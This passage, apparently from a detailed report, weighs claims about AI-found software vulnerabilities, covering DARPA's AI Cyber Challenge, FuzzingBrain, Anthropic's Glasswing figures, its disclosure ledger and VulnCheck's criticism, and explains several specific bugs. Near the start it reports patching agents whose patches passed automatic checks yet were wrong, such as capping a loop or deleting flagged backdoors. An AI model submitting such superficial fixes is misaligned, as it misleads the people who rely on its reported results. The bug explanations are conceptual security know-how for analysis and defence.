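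The planted flaws were a fair test of skill, although a few were artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention three backdoors in the style of hacking contests, each labelled with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them. The number of patches may also overstate how many flaws were properly fixed. The researchers tried two patching agents separately on the planted flaws and reviewed by hand the patches that had passed every automatic check. They judged 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. For example, an agent might fix an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, leaving the cause in place. Most of the finalists' systems did better but made the same kinds of mistake.

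### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

The systems found flaws in the real projects as well as ones the organisers had planted in the contest's copies. At the award ceremony DARPA announced 18 of the real flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Finding the planted flaws made nobody safer, because they existed only in the copies.

Carney's slides for the ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that all 11 patches were for Java programs. Three of them came without any input that triggered the flaw. No system patched any of the six real flaws in C. One of those was in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, and its maintainers had found and fixed it in parallel.

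Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues found 25 distinct real flaws in the contest's records, 10 in C and 15 in Java. The systems had patched 12 of them. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), reports 27 in *Hack to the Future*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in OSTIF to deal with the contest's real finds. OSTIF gave a list of 27 candidates to Ada Logics, a firm with long experience of fuzzing open-source software, which reproduced all of them.

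None of these sources explains the differences, but the extra nine flaws were not found after the contest. Most likely, the teams and organisers had not finished sorting the results when DARPA announced its figure, since they were still disclosing the flaws to maintainers. Different counting rules probably contributed too. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, list three integer overflows in one program separately, which others might have counted as one flaw. The figure of 27 is the best supported, because an outside firm reproduced every flaw it includes.

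Zhang and colleagues' list of 25 is the most detailed public description of what the systems found:

| Project | What it does | Real finds | Faults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Transfers data over networks | 3 | Heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault |
| shadowsocks-libev | Network proxy | 3 | Signed integer overflows |
| Little CMS | Manages colour in images | 1 | Signed integer overflow |
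| Mongoose | Web server for small devices | 1 | Memory leak |
| systemd | Manages services on Linux | 1 | Abort |
| Wireshark | Inspects network traffic | 1 | Stack buffer overflow |
| PDFBox (Java) | Reads and writes PDF files | 9 | Mostly stack overflows and exhausted memory, one missing class |
| POI (Java) | Reads and writes Office files | 4 | Mostly exhausted memory |
| HertzBeat (Java) | Monitors computer systems | 1 | Exhausted memory |
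| Healthcare Data Harmonization (Java) | Converts health records | 1 | Stack overflow |

The last column includes flaws with similar names that are very different. A stack *buffer* overflow, like the one in Wireshark, is a memory-safety bug. A Java stack overflow usually means that a function has called itself until it ran out of room, at which point Java raises an error without corrupting memory. Someone might use such a flaw to crash a service that opens PDFs from strangers, but not, by itself, to steal data or run code.

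Only two of the 25 labels, the buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark, clearly describe memory-safety bugs. The segmentation fault in curl could be a third. An abort means the program stopped itself, often because an internal check failed. A signed integer overflow is an error in C that may be harmless, depending on what the program does with the wrong number.

These labels record what happened in a test harness and don't settle how severe the flaws were, since even a crash-only flaw can rate "high" under CVSS. DARPA, Zhang and colleagues, and Woeste give no severity scores or CVE numbers for the 27 flaws, so readers can't tell from these accounts whether any was serious. Zhang and colleagues withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed all the flaws.

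Woeste reports that some projects had already changed the faulty code by the time Ada Logics reproduced the bug, and that other finds fell outside what the project regards as a security problem. The maintainers of POI, for example, tell users to expect "any type of Exception when processing documents", so they do not count an exception alone as a vulnerability. That rule could exclude most or all of the four finds in POI. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the project had not yet fixed it.

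Woeste doesn't say how many finds were in each group, so the number that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities could be well below 27. Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office behind the contest, called the original 18 "zero days" in the DARPA podcast *AIxCC* (2025). That term overstates at least the systemd flaw, and "bugs" would have been safer for several others. Carney made a similar distinction in slides, adapting a line from the magician Teller to say that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug on which somebody has spent an unreasonable amount of time. Nobody has published that kind of work on the contest's finds.

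### How much of the finding was fuzzing

Every finalist's system combined language models with older tools, so the results don't show that language models beat those tools. All seven systems ran many conventional fuzzers in parallel. Six also used language models to write starting inputs for the fuzzers. Typically, the model read a harness to work out what sort of file it took as input, then wrote a short Python script to produce such files, which the fuzzer then altered. When the fuzzer got stuck, some systems also asked the model for an input that would reach the code beyond the obstacle.

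In five systems, a model also tried to write the crashing input directly. It read a suspicious piece of code, wrote an input to trigger the suspected flaw, checked the result and tried again. These systems passed the model's failed attempts to the fuzzers, because a few random changes might turn a near miss into a crash. When a crash did occur, it was not always clear which part of the system had produced it.

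One team's results suggest that conventional methods found many of the flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug built its search around fuzzing and program analysis and used language models only for supporting jobs, such as writing starting inputs. It spent about $1,100 on models and $38,700 on computing. It had the second-highest score for finding flaws, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but came sixth overall because a fault in its software for submitting patches lost it most of the points for patching. Several rival systems broke down partway through the final, so the scores aren't a clean comparison of techniques. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in total scores to which systems kept running.

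The researchers also tested this more directly by running ordinary fuzzers in parallel, with no language model, on the same challenges. This baseline found 34 of the 63 planted flaws but missed 22 that the finalists found. So ordinary fuzzing could find about 32 of the 54 flaws in DARPA's headline figure, but not the other 22, or about two in five.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of that extra reach to language models. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which had only parallel fuzzing and model-written inputs yet found several flaws that the baseline missed. Their examples also make technical sense. In one challenge, the program reached the faulty code only after decompressing part of the input. When a fuzzer randomly changes a byte of compressed data, the data usually fails to decompress and the program rejects it. A model that has read the code can write a script that builds the dangerous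 data and then compresses it. Other flaws lay behind text patterns, URL encoding or complicated file formats.

But the models often had a strong hint. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges where the system received the recent changes to the code, which ran to at most 1,407 lines in the challenges with planted flaws. Those 15 were half of the 30 flaws planted in challenges of this kind. Where the hybrid systems had to search a whole program, they added only seven of 33 planted flaws to what fuzzing could reach. Reviewing changes as developers make them is a sensible use of these tools, but it is a different task from finding an old flaw in a large program without knowing where to look.

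In 2025, every system failed two challenges in curl that required the input to pass through encryption or similar arithmetic, because the models kept getting the calculations wrong. Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which may have brought down two of the leading systems. The flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow visible only with the right sanitizer, and only the system from Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, handled it.

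All of this concerns planted flaws, which OSS-Fuzz had never had a chance to find, so even the 22 had not survived years of fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues don't report which technique found each real flaw, but the available evidence points towards fuzzing. 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, which came last, both relied on fuzzers to produce their crashing inputs, and each still found at least one real flaw. Some projects also fixed bugs before Ada Logics could report them. Woeste suggests that the teams had already given these projects their fuzzing harnesses, which probably led the projects to the same bugs.

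If that is right, ordinary fuzzers could find at least some of the real flaws once someone had written a suitable harness. The flaws were still new to the maintainers, as Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the third-placed team, said on DARPA's podcast. But fuzzers would then have missed them mainly because nobody had fuzzed that part of the code. The contest gives good evidence that models extend what fuzzers can do, at least when someone points the models to a recent change, but little evidence that the 27 real flaws were beyond fuzzing.

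### FuzzingBrain and the other systems after the contest

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All seven teams had published their code, and DARPA encouraged people to download it. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted Team Atlanta's system to run elsewhere and found 10 new bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight OSS-Fuzz projects. By Woeste's later count, the team had found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects this way, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight.

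FuzzingBrain has published the most detailed results. By February 2026, it had reported 62 findings in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The team rated four findings as critical, 18 as high, 32 as medium and three as low, and the other five have no rating in the summary. More than half were medium, which is plausible given that many were null-pointer crashes, memory leaks or ways to exhaust a program's memory.

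The team assigned these severities itself, using CVSS. "Confirmed" means that the maintainers acknowledged a real bug, not that they agreed with the rating. One finding the team rates as high is a memory-safety bug in OpenLDAP, which many companies use to store staff login details. The bug is in the code that reads LDIF files, a text format for loading entries in bulk. According to FuzzingBrain, the danger arises when those files come from untrusted sources. An administrator who loads only their own files faces much less risk.

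Two of the six findings in the printing system CUPS may be flaws in test code that ordinary users never run. FuzzingBrain places them in "fuzz_array" and "fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts", which look like the names of fuzzing harnesses. The CUPS developers fixed both, so they count among the 36 patches. FuzzingBrain reports a false-positive rate below 5 per cent after its own checks, but maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62 findings.

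The method again combined a language model with conventional fuzzing. The model read each project's code, picked out functions that handle risky data and wrote harnesses for them. LibFuzzer then ran the harnesses, typically for more than 20 hours per target, while AddressSanitizer checked for memory errors. The model mainly helped by extending fuzzing to code that people had not bothered to cover, and FuzzingBrain deliberately chose projects with such gaps. It estimates that writing harnesses by hand for 26 projects would have taken weeks.

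At least one finding was instead a logic flaw, which Address Sanitizer would not detect. The team reported that curl could reuse a connection in a way that bypassed authentication, so a request might go out under the wrong login. FuzzingBrain rated the flaw medium severity, and the curl developers fixed it.

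## What do the claims of hundreds and thousands of zero-days count?

A reader can go through FuzzingBrain's 62 findings one by one. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced totals far too large for that: more than 500 vulnerabilities in February, "thousands" in April and more than 10,000 in May. These figures come from different searches, with very different amounts of checking, so they don't form a single trend.

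### More than 500 in February

Before Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 5 February, its staff put the model in a sandbox with Python, debuggers and fuzzers and let it look for flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). They counted more than 500 previously unknown flaws and called them high-severity. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the search was for memory corruption. That is a sensible place to start, because a sanitizer can confirm many memory errors, but the total leaves out logic flaws.

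A member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher validated each flaw, though Axios doesn't explain how. Maintainers had seen only some of the reports, since Anthropic wrote that it had "begun reporting them" (quoted by TechRadar). Later that month Anthropic cited the figure of 500 when it launched Claude Code Security, a product that scans customers' code, and said it was still working through triage and disclosure. So Anthropic and the outside researchers believed the 500 flaws were real, but most had probably not reached the "accepted" rung of the ladder of evidence.

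It is also unclear who rated them as high-severity. Axios says they range from flaws that could crash a system to flaws that could corrupt memory, but a flaw that only causes a crash is often rated medium severity.

In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the same finds "more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities" in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Anthropic couldn't be sure that maintainers were unaware of the flaws until the maintainers replied, and it later learned that other people had already reported some of them.

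At the time, Anthropic described three of the 500: a crash in GhostScript, which processes PDF files; a buffer overflow in OpenSC, which handles smart cards; and another in CGIF, which handles GIF images. In a comment under Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026), a reader complained that Anthropic had described so few and doubted that anyone could exploit the OpenSC flaw. The first complaint is fair, because outsiders had no way to check more than 99 per cent of the 500.

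Ten weeks later, nobody outside Anthropic could match the 500 flaws to a list. In mid-April VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Of these, 28 were for the Firefox browser and nine for the encryption library wolfSSL. None was for GhostScript, OpenSC or CGIF. The flaws missing from these records could still be real, since projects often fix bugs without requesting a CVE number and fill in the credits inconsistently.

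### "Thousands" in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reported that only selected companies and open-source developers were given access. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, these partners would use the model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic said it had itself found "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" and was working on reporting them to open-source maintainers.

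VulnCheck could tie only one public CVE record to Glasswing that month, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic had also mentioned an old flaw in OpenBSD, another in the video software FFmpeg and several in the Linux kernel, but gave no CVE numbers for them.

Anthropic gave a breakdown six weeks later in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be both real and high or critical.

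If people had confirmed only 1,094 serious flaws by late May, most of the "thousands" claimed in April must have been the model's own estimates. A person had checked every flaw in the February total, so the larger April claim rested on weaker evidence. Readers could not tell this from the word "identified".

Of the 1,752 candidates that were checked, 62.4 per cent held up. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which would justify the word "thousands". The projection is reasonable if the 1,752 were typical of the rest, but Anthropic didn't say how it had chosen them.

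### More than 10,000 in May

The same update contains the largest claim, of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. One sentence credits these to Anthropic and about 50 partners together. Another credits the partners alone, as does Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which followed in June. If the partners alone found them, as seems more likely, the 10,000 are separate from the 6,202 in open-source projects.

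The partners searched their own software. Anthropic wrote that most of them had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and gave the example of Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser.

In one respect this is better evidence than an outsider's report, because Cloudflare's engineers know which parts of their systems an attacker can reach and gain little by exaggerating flaws in their own product. But Anthropic did not say who rated the flaws or whether the partners used a common scale, and it did not list the partners' totals or give an overall count of fixes. It explained that publishing details would put users at risk until they had installed patches. That is a good reason to withhold details of individual flaws,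 but less clearly a reason to withhold how many of the 10,000 someone had reproduced or fixed.

The partners' total therefore can't be placed on the ladder of evidence. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products without announcing it.

### The dashboard, stage by stage

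Anthropic launched a public dashboard for the open-source part on the day of the May update. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its first figures as 1,596 vulnerabilities "disclosed" in 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of those vulnerabilities. "Disclosed" has since confused many readers because, as Coopersmith notes, it means reported to maintainers here, not made public.

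The version that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November has much larger numbers. The ratios in the last column follow from its counts.

| Stage | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged real |
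| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |
| Advisories | 733 | not a count of flaws |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as a distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before any triage. The 37,966 candidates are therefore not established vulnerabilities, and no outside firm had looked at 31,590 of them.

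That backlog is growing. Between the late-August and November versions of the dashboard, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates while firms reviewed 1,368, a ratio of more than eight to one. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

For some candidates, one of six firms reproduces the flaw, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends others without this check, sometimes because the maintainer has asked for every finding. Nearly two thirds of the reports in the November total were sent without it, and Anthropic labels them "May contain false positives". The 94.2 per cent therefore does not cover most of the reports that maintainers received.

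On the first route, the firms judged 6,009 findings to be real, but maintainers received only 1,862 reports, a gap of 4,147. Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not had the capacity to report. However, the disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, had only 193 entries awaiting a report, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Either Anthropic had not yet entered most of the missing findings in the ledger, or it had no plan to report them, perhaps because they repeated other findings or the maintainers already knew about them.

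A finding counts as acknowledged once a maintainer responds to the report, whether or not they agree with it. It counts as patched if the maintainers released a fix after the report, even if they never replied, so some of the 629 patched findings may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones.

The 733 advisories are 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish through the code-hosting site GitHub. There can be more advisories than patched flaws because one flaw can have both types, and some flaws have an advisory but no patch. Even within one type, advisories don't match flaws one to one. The dashboard lists one FreeBSD finding with two CVE numbers, and one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP that covers three findings.

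Maintainers had patched 58 per cent of FuzzingBrain's findings by February. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, says 80 per cent of its 120 findings have been patched. Anthropic's rate is much lower at 12.4 per cent, though it was only 6.1 per cent in May. Volume probably explains part of the difference, since a small team can check each report and follow it up. Maintainers may also have had less time to patch Anthropic's findings. In early September the ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings, so if it was up to date, more than half of November's 5,087 reports were less than two months old.

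Adding up different companies' totals would overstate the number of flaws, because their finds overlap. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* says that AISLE, another company that searches for flaws with AI, found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Both companies could fairly count that flaw as a discovery, so a combined total would include it twice.

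### What the 94.2 per cent means

The true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real, and about one in six candidates has been reviewed. Anthropic prioritises findings rated critical and high when it reports reviewed flaws, so the reviewed candidates may not resemble the rest. The data does not support applying the rate to all 37,966 candidates, which would give about 35,800 real flaws.

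Anthropic counts a finding as "real", or a true positive, even if somebody had already reported the bug. It also includes bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against, or because the faulty code is not normally reachable. Under the definitions used earlier, some of these are bugs and not vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it includes them because it relies on the firms for the count, and learns only after reporting a flaw whether the maintainer plans to fix it. The count is a reasonable measure of whether Claude invents faults, but a poor measure of how many new security problems it has found. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact.

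The firms are independent in that they are separate companies, but Anthropic engaged them for this work. Anthropic also accepts that the firms may sometimes be wrong in either direction.

The rise in the rate is harder to explain than its level, because new reviews alone can't account for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 26 August, 5,008 candidates had been reviewed and 4,576 judged real, or 91.4 per cent. By 2 November the number reviewed had grown by 1,368, but the number judged real had grown by 1,433. Even if all 1,368 newly reviewed candidates had been real, the rate would have reached only 93.2 per cent.

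At least 65 findings that were not in the "real" column in August must have moved into it, or Anthropic changed what it counts. The reason may be innocent; for example, firms may have finished reviews that they had only begun in August. In its notes on changes between versions, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell in November, but does not explain this discrepancy. The improvement from 91.4 to 94.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Claude's findings became more accurate.

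### What the ledger's hashes prove

Anthropic can't publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so the ledger uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed calculation produces from a document. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation and get the same code, and changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different code. But in practice, nobody can recover the document from the code or write a second document with the same code.

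For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic writes a document in a standard format that includes the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings so far. At first it publishes only a date and the document's hash, calculated with a standard method called SHA-3-512. After telling the maintainer, it adds the finding's status and severity. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of bug, and normally the original document too.

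Suppose Anthropic lists a hash in June and reveals the matching document in October, which describes an overflow in an image library. A reader who saved the page in June can hash the document and compare the result with the listed hash. If they match, Anthropic must have had that exact description by June. It can't have copied the flaw from somebody else's report in September, or lowered the original severity rating in the document after the maintainer disagreed.

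The match doesn't show that the flaw exists, because a mistaken report also produces a valid hash. It also doesn't show that Anthropic found the flaw first; the maintainer might have known about it since May. Readers need their own saved copy to establish the date, because the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash.

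A dishonest company could publish hashes of thousands of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules make this harder to hide because Anthropic keeps every hash and marks the findings it withdraws, so readers can count the withdrawals. But readers never learn what a finding was if Anthropic withdraws it before revealing it.

In November the ledger had 7,349 entries. The other 30,617 candidates, about four in five, had no entry of their own, so the hashes are not evidence for the largest number on the dashboard.

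### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's figures since April and is their most persistent critic. His November post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the 37,966 candidates with 217 ledger entries marked "fixed". It also cites 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, about 1,650 duplicates and only 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic. Garrity concluded that the results look like "a staggering failure". His figures are mostly right, but he misinterprets some of them.

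#### 217 fixed or 629 patched?

The dashboard and the ledger have never agreed on the number of repairs, and the difference has grown.

| | May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Difference | 70 | 219 | 412 |

KIberblick treats the 217 as part of the 629. The other 412 are most likely flaws that maintainers have patched but Anthropic has not yet revealed, so they appear as patched on the dashboard but still as "disclosed" in the ledger. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes details, to give users time to update.

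That explanation accounts for only about half the difference. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by late August, and all of those should have passed the 45-day mark by mid-October. Yet the ledger had only 217 fixed entries in November, which leaves about 200 unexplained. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows exceptions, and the company updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the ledger may be out of date. Garrity noticed in June that ten findings were still hidden after the 90-day limit.

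The number of flaws that maintainers have repaired is probably closer to 629 than to 217. Even 629 may be too low, because Anthropic has to search for unannounced patches and may miss some. The lower figure is closer to what outsiders can check. Garrity's statement that Anthropic recorded only 15 additional fixes since September is accurate for the ledger, but the dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period. Patching is still slow compared with the nearly 12,000 new candidates.

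Comparing either number with all 37,966 candidates is misleading, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 5,087 reports are a fairer base and give a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with VulnCheck's 0.6 per cent.

#### Duplicates, withdrawals and late reports

A "duplicate" in Anthropic's ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,654 in November (1,670 in its own table). Garrity took the increase as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But the label does not cover bugs that somebody else had already reported; Anthropic may withdraw those entries or note them elsewhere. EconoTimes adds that the two September entries had the label "merged", so the categories are not directly comparable.

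Anthropic explained in November that many of the findings it had reported to maintainers were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting the duplicates. Maintainers had therefore received more than one report of some bugs.

Most of the duplicates were probably among the unverified reports, where they may have made up about a third of the total. In early October Anthropic said that it had sent nearly 5,000 of these reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, according to Poireault. A month later the dashboard counted 3,225 direct reports, and the drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates. The October figures for reports sent were inflated, and volunteers did some of the sorting that would have revealed this.

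The 419 withdrawals can't all be false positives. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also if it edits the details, which requires a new hash. The ledger's totals don't show how many of the withdrawals were false positives. VulnCheck is still right that Anthropic's true-positive rate isn't corrected for what happens after review. Nothing in the published definition indicates that the rate falls when a maintainer rejects a finding that a firm had approved.

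Garrity's concern about delay has better support in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). In September, Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 entries then marked fixed, a ratio of about one to eleven. These bugs were real, and Claude may well have found them independently, but they were no longer zero-days when Anthropic reported them, and the reports protected nobody. The ratio could rise if candidates wait longer for review while more people search the same code with similar tools.

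#### 442 CVE records

VulnCheck compiled its list of 442 CVE records from the public catalogue, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger. The list amounts to about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 records published in 2026 up to early November. It is the most useful part of VulnCheck's work because readers can look up each flaw without relying on Anthropic's totals.

The list and the dashboard count different things. In April, 28 of the list's first 40 records were for Firefox and came from a separate collaboration with Mozilla. The dashboard's public list contains none of those 28. The 442 leave out flaws that maintainers fixed without a CVE number and flaws that Glasswing partners fixed privately. The number therefore includes results from outside the open-source project and undercounts what Claude found overall.

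Garrity also wrote that he had tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic "has disclosed itself", comparing his 442 CVE records with the 217 fixed entries. The dashboard's 230 CVE records are a closer comparison, and his list is still nearly twice as long as that, partly because it covers more of Anthropic's work.

Two smaller misreadings of the ledger make Anthropic look better in one case and worse in the other. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", which makes Anthropic look more open than it was, because most entries contain little more than a hash and a status. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number of "disclosed" findings. EconoTimes reports 5,087 entries with that label, while VulnCheck's breakdown has 4,866. The difference of 221 is almost exactly the number marked fixed, so the larger total probably also includes flaws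 that Anthropic disclosed and maintainers then repaired.

#### Where the criticism holds

VulnCheck's point about the gap between Anthropic's announcements and the evidence available at the time is well supported. In April, Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws when outsiders could link only one CVE record to the project. That flaw was still missing from the ledger in June, although it had appeared on the dashboard by November.

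Garrity is also right that the work of checking has moved towards maintainers. In October Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), these maintainers receive the model's reports without human review. Anthropic says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. But maintainers who join take on the checking that outside firms do on the reviewed route, and curl's developers rejected most of the reports they had assessed from one batch. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do, so its reports can seem more urgent than they are.

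Anthropic and VulnCheck both have a commercial interest in these figures. Anthropic used the February figure to promote a security product, and EconoTimes reported that the company began presenting its share offering to investors on 10 November, the day after VulnCheck's post. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as KIberblick observes, ends its posts with an invitation to buy it. These interests don't make the figures false, but each company chose the number that suited its headline. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing definitions and counts detailed enough for a critic to find the discrepancies, and VulnCheck for going through them.

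Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If Anthropic updates the ledger on time, outsiders should then be able to see what these flaws are, and check them, much sooner.

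## Did fuzzers and human auditors really miss these bugs?

Anthropic's totals can't show whether its models find bugs that older methods cannot, because most of the flaws are still secret. But the company has published the details of a few. Claude Opus 4.6 found three by February 2026, in CGIF, Ghostscript and OpenSC, and Claude Mythos Preview found another two by April, in the OpenBSD operating system and the video software FFmpeg. All five were real, and the maintainers have fixed them. It is harder to tell whether fuzzers and human auditors had ever had a fair chance of finding them.

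### A GIF that grows when compressed

CGIF is a library for writing GIF images. GIF compresses images with a method called LZW, which replaces repeated sequences of pixels with codes. The compressor starts with a table containing one code for each colour. When it finds a new sequence, it adds a code for it to the table so that it can write the sequence as a single code next time. A picture of a clear sky compresses well because it repeats the same sequences of blue pixels.

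CGIF's developers assumed that the compressed picture would always be smaller than the original. That assumption fails if almost no sequence repeats. The compressor then writes about one code per pixel, and each code adds an entry to the table, which holds at most 4,096 entries in a GIF. When the table is full, the compressor writes a "clear" code and starts a new table. The clear code doesn't stand for any pixel, so the compressed picture can have more codes than the original has pixels, and CGIF then writes past the end of its memory.

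Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who described the three February flaws for Anthropic, argued that a fuzzer could miss the CGIF flaw even if it ran every line and took every branch. They are right because each step also happens in harmless pictures and only the total is wrong. Random noise probably wouldn't trigger the flaw either. In a few thousand random pixels with 256 colours, about a hundred pairs of neighbouring colours repeat by chance, and each repeat saves a code. The fuzzer would need a long picture with almost no repeated pairs, and coverage feedback would not guide it towards one.

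This flaw would have been difficult to find by fuzzing, but it isn't clear that anyone had tried very hard. The argument about full coverage is hypothetical, and Anthropic did not report how much fuzzing CGIF had received. A programmer who knew LZW well could also have found the flaw by reading the code.

### Ghostscript and OpenSC

Claude found the other two February flaws by simpler means. In the PDF software Ghostscript, it first tried fuzzing and then read the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the project's change history, noticed an earlier security fix, and looked for other calls to the same function, finding one that the developers had not fixed. The Hacker News (2026) described the flaw as a missing bounds check, which could crash the program.

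To trigger this bug, a fuzzer would have had to generate a document that reached the unfixed code with a value outside the permitted range. That may well be difficult, but Claude had an easier method. It knew from the earlier fix what to look for, as Big Sleep did in the variant analysis that led to its first SQLite bug. Anyone who had checked the fix carefully could have found the same gap. Claude's failed attempt at fuzzing is only weak evidence that the bug is hard to find that way, since Anthropic doesn't say how long the attempt lasted.

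In the smart-card software OpenSC, fuzzing and reading the code again revealed no bugs. Claude then searched for functions that programmers often misuse. One of these, strcat, adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that there is room. Claude found a place where the code called strcat several times in a row, which could cause an overflow.

Here Anthropic did check what existing fuzzers had done, and found that they seldom reached the line because the input must first meet many conditions. To trigger the bug, the input must also contain enough text to overflow the buffer. This is good evidence that fuzzers had barely tested the line, but not that the flaw was subtle. C programmers have known for decades that strcat is dangerous, and a text search lists every use of it in seconds. Working out which uses are unsafe is tedious, and apparently nobody had done it here.

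In a message on Openwall (2026), a reader traced all three fixes two weeks after the announcement and noted the lack of CVE numbers. CGIF had released its fix, but Ghostscript had not yet released its own.

### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. It is in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver confirms which ones have arrived. With an option called SACK, which OpenBSD added in 1998, the receiver can also confirm later bytes when earlier ones are missing. Suppose an OpenBSD machine has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The machine keeps a list of the gaps, or "holes", which here has one entry, 11 to 14.

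Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the flaw combines two mistakes. First, OpenBSD checked that the end of a newly confirmed range was valid, but not the start. The missing check is normally harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. An auditor who noticed it might reasonably have moved on.

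The second mistake matters only if one message both deletes the last hole and adds a new one. OpenBSD then tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. No message should be able to do both, because the range it confirms would have to start before the old hole and also after the highest byte confirmed so far.

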